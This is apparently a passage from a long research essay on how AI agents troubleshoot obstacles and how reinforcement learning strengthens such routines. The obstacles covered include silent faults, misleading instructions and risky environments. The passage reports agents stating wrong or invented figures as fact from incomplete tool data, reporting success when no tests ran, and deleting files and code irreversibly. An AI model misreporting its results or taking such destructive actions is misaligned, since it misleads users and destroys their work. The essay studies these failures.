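Routines and fluid adaptation also fail differently. A routine tends to fail by running out of candidates, or by producing a wrong answer with no warning, as when halving identifies the first change as the cause of a problem that was really caused by a full disk. Fluid adaptation tends to fail through a false theory. Someone who has seen the codes 10, 17 and 24 will confidently enter 31, and will be wrong if the owner has just changed the daily step from 7 to 9. That mistake is useful because it shows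 that the old rule no longer holds, which an agent that tries every code would not notice.

### Tests that could separate them

These differences suggest several ways to test an agent. Each involves altering a working environment and watching how the agent's performance changes.

One test is to replace every error message with the word "failed" and leave everything else unchanged. An agent that relied mainly on the diagnoses other people had written into those messages should do much worse. But people would do worse too. If Elasticsearch refused to start without giving a reason, ordinary users would probably never find the setting they needed to change. The test is therefore fair only if the cause can still be found by observation. A program that fails on every file above a certain size would be suitable, because trying a few files of different sizes would reveal the cause. The tester should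 also compare the agent's drop in performance with that of people who are new to the program.

A tester can replace the names of all commands, settings and files with invented words, in both the program and its manual. The agent then can't easily use what it remembers about the program, but its routine of reading the manual still works. If the tester also removes the manual, the agent has only its own observations and general habits.

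*General intelligence requires reward-based pretraining*, a 2025 position paper, describes experiments close to this test. Language models had to carry out algorithmic tasks in esoteric programming languages, which look very unlike the common ones. The models' reasoning transferred poorly, and the paper suggests this is because their reasoning is tied to their knowledge. The models were from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may have changed a lot since. Some of the difficulty may also have come from the languages' strange rules rather than their unfamiliar names.

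A tester who changes only a task's labels can't assume that the task is unfamiliar to the model. A comment on the crystallised-intelligence post cites a trace of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on an ARC puzzle. The model had received the grid as plain numbers, but its reasoning mentioned green and magenta, apparently because it knew the puzzle format well enough to supply the usual colours. The trace doesn't prove that the model had seen that particular puzzle.

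Another test is to change how the environment behaves once the agent is doing well. An agent that never formed a rule carries on as inefficiently as before. One that formed a rule gets worse for a while and then recovers. One that relies on a stored heuristic and cannot revise it gets worse and doesn't recover.

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* proposes a related "trap" game, such as a chess variant in which controlling the centre is bad. Reversed riddles are a simpler example. Models used to answer the well-known version of a riddle even when it had been altered, but the post says they now tend to notice the change. It also concedes that people often fall for traps and need time to learn a new situation, so it is unclear what standard to hold models to. How quickly an agent recovers, compared with people, seems a better standard than whether it fell into the trap at all.

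Counting actions shows a difference that success rates hide, since two agents that both succeed can differ enormously in how much they had to try. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, score agents on this. A tester has to decide what to count, though. According to a comment on the same post, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on the first ARC test at about $200 per task, while GPT-5.5, then the best performer on the harder ARC-AGI-2, cost $1.87 per task. GPT-5.5 still used 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per task on puzzles that people can mostly solve at a glance. The commenter took this as a sign of brute force.

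Long, expensive thinking is not very strong evidence against fluid adaptation. Chollet's formula penalizes experience but not thinking, so a model can think for a long time about a few examples without lowering its score. Cotton-Barratt defines fluid intelligence as improvement through long thinking. The price of solving the puzzles also fell about a hundredfold while the puzzles got harder. It is better to count actions in the environment, because each one gives the agent another observation to learn from.

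The crystallised-intelligence post also suggests making a model unlearn a principle and seeing whether it can work the principle out again. In theory this would be the cleanest test, because the tester would know exactly what the model lacked. But it is hard to be sure that a model has lost something completely, and one that kept a trace of the old knowledge could appear to rediscover the principle.

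### Two hard cases

A technician who has never seen a certain pump might follow the manufacturer's flowchart. If the pressure is below 2 bar, the technician checks the inlet valve, and if the valve is open, replaces the filter. The technician may fix the pump in these four steps without any idea of how it works. This looks like a pure case of routine, because the manufacturer's engineers formed the abstractions and wrote them into the chart.

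Counting actions would not reveal that the technician depends on the chart. Four steps is an excellent result, and someone who had to work out the pump's behaviour from scratch would need many more. But if the tester takes the chart away, the technician has no other way to find the fault. If the owner has fitted a different kind of valve, the chart may lead the technician to a filter that works fine. Counting actions therefore has to be combined with one of the other tests, because on its own it favours whoever has the best manual.

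Even this case is not purely routine. Suppose the chart refers to the inlet valve, but the pump has two unlabeled valves. The technician might reason that water has to come in from the tank and pick the valve on that side. The chart did not contain that small step. Routines probably depend on many small inferences like this, and an agent that could not make them would get stuck even with good instructions.

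A scientist who designs a controlled experiment also uses a learned routine, even though the work looks like fluid adaptation. The routine is to change one thing at a time, and schoolchildren learn it. A laboratory that screens its four-thousandth compound with a standard procedure needs about as little new abstraction as the technician with the flowchart.

Choosing what to vary is harder. Oliver Sourbut's 2025 essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* separates general principles of exploration, such as open-mindedness and planning for new observations, from research taste, a feel for which experiments will be informative. The principles carry over between fields to some extent, but taste comes mostly from experience in the field itself, so a good experimenter who changes fields has to rebuild it. An agent with excellent general routines would similarly have to develop taste in a field that nobody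 had written about.

The physician Ignaz Semmelweis faced this problem at a Vienna hospital in the 1840s. Childbed fever killed far more women in one maternity ward than in the ward next to it. Semmelweis tested the differences one at a time. Women in the second ward gave birth lying on their sides, so he had the first ward do the same, but the deaths continued. A priest walked through the first ward ringing a bell on his way to the dying, which might have frightened the patients. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route without the bell, and that made no difference either.

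Semmelweis had properly changed one thing at a time, but this failed because the true cause was not on his list. Then a student's knife cut his colleague Jakob Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died with symptoms much like those of the women. Semmelweis concluded that matter from corpses had caused both his illness and theirs, and that medical students carried it on their hands from the dissecting room to the first ward. The midwives who trained in the second ward did no dissections. Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the first ward's death rate fell to about that of the second.

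The hand-washing trial was again a routine, as was almost everything before it. The fluid part was inferring, from one man's death, a cause that nobody had listed. This was a full abstraction because it also covered cases Semmelweis had not yet seen, although the first version was too narrow. After several women died when doctors examined them straight after a patient with a festering cancer, Semmelweis extended the rule from corpses to any decaying matter.

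## Which obstacles explain themselves and which do not

Nothing in the first ward pointed Semmelweis to the cause of the deaths. The argument from routines assumes that such obstacles are unusual and that most unfamiliar obstacles come with information a general procedure can use.

This premise looks strongest in software, which has error messages, manuals, forums and undo because human users kept getting stuck, and agents can use them too. A cell culture that dies overnight comes with none of these, and some of the environments in which researchers test agents offer almost as little help. ALFWorld, a simulated household, gives the same uninformative reply to failed commands, and some puzzle games have no instructions.

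For *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers that use MCP, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Nearly every message gave the cause of the failure, but only 949 also gave a next step. An agent that gets stuck while using an MCP server therefore usually learns what went wrong but has to find the remedy elsewhere.

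### Obstacles that announce themselves

An obstacle is easiest to overcome when the program reports an error and someone has documented the remedy, as with Elasticsearch's memory limit. All seven routines are available, but reading the error and looking up the remedy are usually enough.

Agents seldom miss an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and made one tool call go wrong in most runs. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time. They also coped fairly well. Because the models behave somewhat randomly, two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time, and the figure was still 59% or 60% after a timeout or a renamed parameter. Only the loss of a whole tool lowered it much, to 40%.

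Small models are worse at choosing what to do next. Models have to learn even the simplest routine, retrying. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested open models after temporary errors such as a dropped connection, where the right action was to repeat the call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

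A clear error message also does not help if the agent cannot apply the remedy. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and injected nine types of fault. When the system denied permission to read a file, the agents found the right answer only 6.6% of the time, and mostly reported that they could not get the data. When the agents were allowed to change the file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the same error message and the same freedom to act on it, rose only from zero to 4.2%.

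Manuals may matter less in practice than the Elasticsearch example suggests. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that a failure prompted only 7.5% of coding agents' visits to documentation, and that documentation played a part in only 5.4% of their recoveries. Presumably the agents mostly relied on the error message and what they already knew.

Some obstacles are easy to detect but undocumented. Suppose a company's in-house billing program stops with "error 4012", and nobody ever wrote down what the number means. Looking it up or searching for it won't help, but the agent can still tell failure from success, so it can retry, change one thing at a time, halve the input file to find the bad record, or test a hypothesis.

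Xu and Wu tested how well five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, continued a task after a failed call. In one condition, the only error message was "Operation failed." When the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a number in the wrong format, the agent could find it by rereading the call. Agents given only that message recovered in 80% to 98% of these runs, and a full explanation changed the recovery rate by at most four percentage points.

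Agents depend on diagnostic feedback mainly when the cause of a failure lies outside the call, where they cannot see it. When a login had expired, recovery rose from 61% to 82% if the error message gave the cause. When the session lacked a permission, recovery was 0% whether or not the message gave the cause, and reached 53% only when the message named the tool that would fix the problem.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in manuals. An agent had to add a function that followed a rule the existing code did not reveal. On each of three codebases, it failed all three attempts without a description of the rule and succeeded in all three with one. A description that only restated readable code did not help. Three attempts is a very small sample, but the result is not surprising, since an agent cannot discover by troubleshooting a rule that only a person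 knows.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

A strange programming language is harder to deal with than most other obstacles that produce visible feedback. The interpreter, the program that runs the code, reports errors and shows the output, but the agent's usual coding habits do not apply. In Brainfuck, for instance, programs are written with only eight symbols, for operations such as moving a pointer and changing numbers in memory.

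In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models 80 simple problems in esoteric programming languages. The models scored between 0% and 11%, although the best could solve all of the same problems in Python or JavaScript. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let six agents work on the problems in four of the languages, with files, a command line and an interpreter that they could run as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting solved 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The two studies used different models, so feedback can't explain all of the improvement, but the improvement is large and supersedes the older finding that reasoning transfers poorly to esoteric languages.

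The weaker agents had the same interpreter but benefited little from it. Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7%. Giving agents more interpreter runs helped Opus, but Haiku stayed near the bottom. So usable information from the environment is not enough on its own.

The best agents stood out because they wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. This let them use named variables and reusable functions. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Explaining the method in words left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 12 solved problems, but giving it a small library of working Python helpers raised that to 64.

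"Work in a language you know and translate" is general advice that any programmer might give, and the best agents may well have stored it as a routine. But the advice alone didn't help Sonnet. The hard part was building a translator that followed Brainfuck's rules, which required an accurate picture of how the language behaves. This looks like fluid adaptation helped by a great deal of stored skill in Python, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

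### Silent obstacles

Some failures produce no error message. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5 whose command to enter a project's folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean the command had worked, and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

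Most of the seven routines would work on a fault like this, but the agent starts them only when it sees a sign of trouble. Here the agent needed to print the name of the current folder to check a result that looked fine. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists other faults that call for the same kind of check, including tools that report success without doing anything and tools that return an outdated copy of the data.

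Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared silent and announced faults directly. They gave nine models 400 tasks and made chosen tools fail, either with an explicit error or with a well-formed but wrong result. Some faults vanished when the agent tried again, and others were permanent, so that the agent had to find another way or sensibly give up. Even after a warning that tools might fail, the models' average recovery rates were very different:

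| | Explicit error | Wrong result, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Fault disappears on retry | 81% | 28% |
| Fault is permanent | 38% | 18% |

When a retry was enough to fix the problem, an error message made recovery about three times as likely. Similarly, the agents Kraishan tested treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of runs, compared with 91.3% for explicit errors. Some of these responses did not reflect real detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked.

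The agent often doesn't mention the problem in its final answer. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs with this kind of incomplete data. They hardly ever repeated the faulty call to see whether it gave the same result.

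Telling agents to check has had mixed results. Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, and it made no measurable difference. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, but this did not help with incomplete tables because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing. However, the warning used by Zhu and colleagues, which also outlined what to do about failures, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on temporary silent faults from 7% to 43%. This supports the argument from routines, as it suggests that some models already have a suitable routine but fail to start it.

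Another remedy is to alert the agent to silent faults. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested software that checks each tool's result and, when something is wrong, attaches a warning that lists tools that might help. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success on difficult silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain is large, but most runs still failed. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well check their results more carefully.

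### Misleading feedback

Feedback can also be misleading. The instructions for pyflow, a code analysis program, included a command for running its tests from a folder that no longer existed. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) planted small bugs in pyflow and had two models fix them. The agents used the outdated command in 78 of 80 runs. It ran no tests, but the system often reported success because the agents had used a second command to shorten the output.

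The incorrect instructions did little harm. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls than when the instructions were correct. The instructions misled the agents at first, but they soon found the tests by searching the project. They never corrected the instructions, so the next agent would lose the same time.

False documentation does more harm when nothing in the environment contradicts it. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents chose the better of two ways to write code 100% of the time when the project's written standard recommended it, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard recommended the worse way. Both ways presumably ran without errors, so nothing prompted the agents to start a troubleshooting routine.

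Even a true message can mislead an agent if it recommends a step the agent can't take. Half of the next steps in Xu and Wu's collection depend on something the server can't detect about its user, such as whether the user can open a terminal. When a login had expired, agents recovered in 82% of runs if the message gave only the cause. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do, cut this to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%. It usually left the repair to the user, although it had a tool that would have logged it in.

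The result was stranger for rate limits, which cap how often a program may call a service. Agents recovered in 59% of runs when the error message was "Operation failed." but in only 5% when it accurately stated that the limit had been reached. Agents that did not know the reason tried again, which worked, while agents that knew it mostly stopped. On a real service, stopping might have been sensible. These failures come from following feedback too faithfully, and the natural remedy is for agents to test an instruction against the environment before giving up on the goal.

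The model's own memory may also mislead it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) found that models tend to stick to outdated ways of calling a software library even when given current information. Finding the right page then doesn't help, because the model still writes the old code.

### Obstacles that are dangerous to probe

Suppose a script that moves customer records to a new database stops halfway. Running it again may duplicate the records, and changing one setting at a time means experimenting on live data. Narrowing down the fault by halves might take ten such runs. The agent can still safely read the error, consult the manual and search for similar cases. If it first copies the database, the other routines become safe too. Whether trial and error is safe therefore depends on backups and undo as much as on the fault.

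Programmers normally keep every saved version of their code, which makes mistakes easier to undo than in most other work. Even so, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and in 40% of those where the outcome was known, nobody could fully undo the harm. Some of the lost work had not yet been saved to the version history. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it examined. In one, a coding assistant spent eight hours deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 lines that did not work.

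*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) counted 13 such incidents that involved no attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. The increase may partly reflect wider use of agents. People also don't report risky commands that turn out fine, and some of the agents in these incidents were not troubleshooting when they caused the damage. The reports are therefore good evidence that irreversible mistakes happen, but they provide very little evidence of how often agents meet obstacles where such mistakes are possible.

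### How often each kind occurs

Nobody seems to have classified the obstacles in ordinary work by the feedback they give and counted each kind. The closest data come from Zhao and colleagues, who studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of realistic command-line tasks. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 1,184 of them failed.

Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But before the point where a run could no longer be saved, the agent reacted to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

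That comparison makes the failed agents look more careless than they were. In a typical failed run, the agent made the decisive mistake at about step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible sign of failure appeared at about step 16. Many agents therefore had little to react to while they could still recover. In 28% of failed runs there was no error signal at all, which is probably the best available estimate of the share of failures on such tasks that give no warning.

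In 57.9% of failed runs, the information needed to avoid the decisive mistake was available, but the agent ignored it, forgot it, misread it or never checked. The most common cause of failure, at 30.7%, was an untested assumption. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0%, and blockers in the environment for only 8.8%. These findings support the premise that usable information is usually available, but they also count against the argument, because agents often failed to use that information despite having routines for doing so. Newer models fail less often, and the proportions may have changed.

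In a survey cited by Mehtiyev and colleagues, an automatic check flagged possibly outdated references in the agent instructions of 23.0% of 356 software projects. This is only a rough measure of how often agents encounter outdated instructions, because some of the flags will be false alarms and an agent encounters an outdated reference only if its task involves it.

### Errors of perception

A routine depends on how the model interprets the feedback. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that received the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and put the files in the wrong place. The researchers count this case among the failures caused by untested assumptions. Plain misreadings of output or error messages caused another 4.4% of the failures.

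Images are much harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, perception errors accounted for 53% of failures and reasoning errors for only 5%.

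More reasoning hardly helps with vision questions. Kelly and colleagues used a strict score that counts a question only if the model correctly answers four versions of it, four times each. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort increased this score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. Asking again is not a reliable fix either, because about half of the shortfall on the strict score, averaged over all models and question types, came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

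An agent that works from screenshots could fail in the same way by missing a greyed-out button or clicking one row too low. It might then carefully test several explanations for a problem that does not exist. The 73% can't be used as a rate for such work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, more than half of those questions included images, and the models had no tools. An agent can often read the text behind a web page instead of the screen. Vision is also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on the strict measure for vision questions, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%.

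### What "most" has to mean

Small failure rates compound over a long task. If a task has 20 independent obstacles and an agent must clear all of them, an agent that clears 95% of obstacles finishes 36% of tasks, and one that clears 99% finishes 82%. To finish 90% of tasks, an agent would need to clear about 99.5% of obstacles.

Kelly and colleagues give a real example of this compounding. On a single try, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of their questions correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8%, a gap of less than seven points. On the strict score, which requires sixteen correct answers, the models got 63.0% and 92.4% respectively.

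The calculation assumes that an agent's failures are independent. If they all fell in the same 5% of tasks, the agent would finish the other 95%. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one version of a question only weakly predicted failure on the others, so the assumption was nearly right there. Obstacles in a single piece of software are probably more closely related, since an agent that misunderstands the program will keep failing. Agents can also work around some obstacles, as they did with pyflow's outdated test command. Related obstacles and workarounds both make the simple formula too pessimistic, by an unknown amount.

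The average also hides differences between kinds of obstacle. Suppose an agent clears 99% of announced obstacles and 60% of silent ones, and each task contains nineteen announced obstacles and one silent one. The agent clears 97% of obstacles on average but finishes only 50% of tasks. Without the silent obstacle, it would finish 83%. The silent obstacle accounts for about two-thirds of the obstacles the agent fails to clear. These numbers are invented, but when an agent is much better at announced obstacles, a large share of its failures will come from the few silent ones.

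Rare obstacles can also matter more than common ones. An agent compiling a company's sales figures may get past nineteen problems with passwords, file formats and missing programs, then add up only half the rows because the last file arrived incomplete. The total is wrong even though the agent cleared 95% of its obstacles. If it had been stuck on a password instead, someone would at least have known that the work was unfinished.

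In research the imbalance may be even greater. Most problems in a laboratory in a given week are probably jammed equipment, mislabelled samples and software that will not install. An agent that handled all of these would have an excellent record with obstacles, even if it missed a discovery by dismissing as noise the one measurement that contradicted the theory.

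## How reinforcement learning strengthens a routine, and when it fails to

In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, more than half of the failed agents had the information they needed but did not use it. Training could fix this if the argument is right to assume that RL reliably strengthens troubleshooting routines. Whether it does depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit and what the model already did before training.

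### How a reward becomes a habit

Most of the experiments below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The model first produces a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16, from the same starting point. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A checker then gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the algorithm converts the reward into an *advantage*:

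advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a program won't start, and a model makes 8 attempts to fix it. In two of them it reads the error message and succeeds. In the other six it guesses and fails. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58.

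GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *RAGEN*), so this calculation doesn't identify reading the message as the step that mattered. If a successful agent also listed the same folder three times and renamed a file for no reason, the algorithm reinforces those steps just as strongly.

Useless steps get less reinforcement than useful ones only because they also occur in failures. If all eight rollouts list the folder, the upward push from the two successes roughly cancels the downward push from the six failures (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58). Reading the error message occurs only in the successes, so it gets a net push of +3.46. But if the useless renaming happened in both successes and only two of the failures, it would get +2.31 by coincidence. Such coincidences average out over many groups, though a useless habit that nearly always accompanies a useful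 one can last a long time.

When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. Wang and colleagues therefore trained only on the tasks whose rewards varied most. In Frozen Lake, a small navigation game, training with a related algorithm called PPO normally became unstable after about 100 updates. Keeping the most variable 75% of the tasks delayed the instability to about 140 updates, and keeping only 50% prevented it.

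A routine has to appear occasionally before RL can strengthen it. If a model reads the error message in 25% of its rollouts, a group of eight has a 90% chance of containing at least one such rollout. If it does so in only 1% of rollouts, that chance falls to about 8%, and at 0.1% it is under 1%. A lone success in a group of eight gets a large advantage (+2.65), so RL can strengthen a rare habit quickly once it appears, but it may take a very long time to appear.

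Ordinary troubleshooting routines easily meet this requirement. The internet has many accounts of people reading error messages, searching for them and trying again, so a model trained to predict such text will sometimes do the same. Less common habits, such as systematically mapping an unfamiliar program before using it, may be too rare for RL to reinforce.

### The habits a model starts with

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether RL depends on a model's earlier habits. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models solved similarly few puzzles at first, but after identical training with PPO, Qwen solved about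 60% and Llama 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (reasoning from the target to the starting numbers). Before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To find out whether this explained the gap, the researchers trained Llama on example solutions that contained the habits, then repeated the RL. This time, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

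The examples worked equally well when all their answers were wrong. Placeholder text of the same length did not help, leaving Llama at about 30% to 35%. Llama therefore seems to have needed the habits themselves rather than correct answers or longer reasoning. In another experiment, extra pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in the four habits also let Llama match Qwen. This is close to how a model would pick up troubleshooting routines from forum threads.

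When the examples included all four habits, however, RL increased backtracking and verification but reduced the use of subgoals and backward chaining. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped commenting on its results and tried one solution after another until one worked. Trial and error works well in Countdown because a wrong attempt has almost no consequences. A model trained mostly on such tasks could learn to prefer it even where mistakes do serious harm.

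The models in this experiment got no feedback from an environment while reasoning. The result still fits the algorithm closely, because RL amplified useful habits a model already had and did little for a model that lacked them.

### Does RL create skills or only sharpen them?

If RL needs a habit to start from, it may only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by RL beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

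In one RL training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model favor solutions it can already produce and lose some of the rarer ones. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did increase the range of problems a model could solve.

Routines could still substitute for fluid adaptation even if this conclusion is right. Language models already sometimes read error messages and change one thing at a time, so RL would only need to make them do so reliably. The loss of rare solutions is more worrying, because an agent needs them when its usual routines fail.

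Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion with an artificial task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented 25 text operations and gave them meaningless names so that a model could not guess what they did. One operation wraps every character in brackets, and another deletes adjacent repeats. The order matters. Deleting repeats from "aab" and then wrapping gives «a»«b», but wrapping first separates the two a's, so nothing gets deleted and the result is «a»«a»«b».

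The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each operation on its own. They then used RL on problems with one or two operations, and tested the model on operations left out of the RL stage. Its accuracy rose even on chains longer than any it had practised, from 5% to about 30% for three operations and from 1% to 15% for four. After RL on single operations alone, accuracy on chains of three was near zero. Ordinary training on correct solutions to two-operation problems never raised it above 2.6%.

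The earlier model did not catch up on hard problems when given more attempts. For chains of five, the RL model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On easy problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier study mostly tested problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so the models had little need to learn anything new during RL.

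The skill of combining operations also transferred to Countdown. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles, and 35% after RL on the text operations alone. A model that had practised combining operations but lacked the basics of Countdown failed completely. This suggests that RL can teach an agent to combine a log reader, a search and an undo command into a longer procedure, if it can already use each one and some training tasks require combining them. Real troubleshooting steps are much less tidy than these operations, so the effect may differ in size.

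Experiments with agents have since given mixed results. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the RL model solved 81 and the base model 77.

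The RL model gained five questions over the base model and lost one. Zhai and colleagues take this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but with only six questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time even if RL had made no difference. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model trained to copy expert solutions to the same practice problems solved only 73 questions. It missed nine that the RL model solved and solved only one that the RL model missed. Even Zhai and colleagues describe the RL model as putting more weight on strategies the base model already had.

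Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, found that ordinary GRPO did not expand the range of problems their coding agent could solve. The agent saw the result of running its program and could then revise it. Before RL, the model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. After ordinary GRPO, it solved 64% on a single attempt, which made it much more reliable but was still below the earlier 69%.

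But Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that RL agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Their explanation makes the two sides look closer. The RL agent's individual actions were nearly as plausible under the base model as the base model's own, but its complete successful rollouts were far more likely under the RL model than under the base model.

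On long tasks, making existing skills more reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task contains ten errors, and the base model recovers from each one half the time. It gets through all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average, so 64 attempts give it only a 6% chance of success. If RL raises each recovery rate to 90%, the agent succeeds 35% of the time on a single attempt, and almost certainly within 64. A test would record the task as newly solvable, even though the base model could already make every recovery.

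### Recovering from errors

Zhu, Jin and colleagues also provide the best direct evidence that RL strengthens troubleshooting. They placed a 4-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained version in the same situations partway through a task and scored each model's next action. In typical situations the RL version was no better, choosing the better action in 46.8% of cases in a coding environment and 42.8% in Frozen Lake.

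The researchers then inserted a wrong action just before the models took over. Now the RL version chose the better action in 67.3% of cases in coding and 65.7% in Frozen Lake. It also finished the task more often than the base model, in 38.5% of coding runs compared with 22.9%, and in 51.3% of Frozen Lake runs compared with 38.6%. The training had rewarded only final success, yet the improvement appeared mainly where something had gone wrong, as the argument from routines predicts.

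This ability helps only when the model has enough turns to use it. With ten turns per coding task, a larger model with 8 billion parameters solved 66.5% of the tasks within eight attempts after RL, compared with 56.8% before. With a quarter of the turns, the RL model solved only 31.5%, compared with 42.8% for the base model. A program that works on the tenth turn gets the same reward as one that works on the first, so training does not encourage care in the early turns. During the smaller model's coding training, the quality of individual steps even fell slightly while overall success rose.

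An agent with this habit could do well in a sandbox and badly on a live customer database, where the first mistake may be permanent. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used what seems a fairly simple remedy, varying the number of turns at random during training and telling the model how many remained. After this training, the larger model solved 45.5% of the coding tasks with a quarter of the turns and 66.8% with all of them.

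### Task rewards and narrow exploration

An agent recovers from an error more easily when it knows what else it could try. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents discover their options on their own. They tested agents in three text-based environments: ALFWorld, the simulated household; ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments; and TextCraft, where they combine materials according to hidden recipes.

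For each environment, the researchers extracted a list of checkpoints from the simulator's internal state. These were places to visit, objects to find, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. Their measure, exploration checkpoint coverage (ECC), is the share of the M checkpoints that an agent discovers during an exploration run τ:

ECC(τ) = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

The term 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] is 1 if the agent discovers checkpoint cᵢ during the run and 0 if it doesn't, so an agent that discovers 12 of 40 checkpoints scores 30%. A program detects discoveries by matching text from the environment, so the score doesn't depend on grading by another model.

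In the main test, agents had up to 100 steps and no task. Their instructions were to explore freely and learn as much as they could. Each agent then summarised what it had learned, and a fixed agent running on Qwen3-4B used the summary to attempt real tasks. The results, averaged over the three environments, were as follows:

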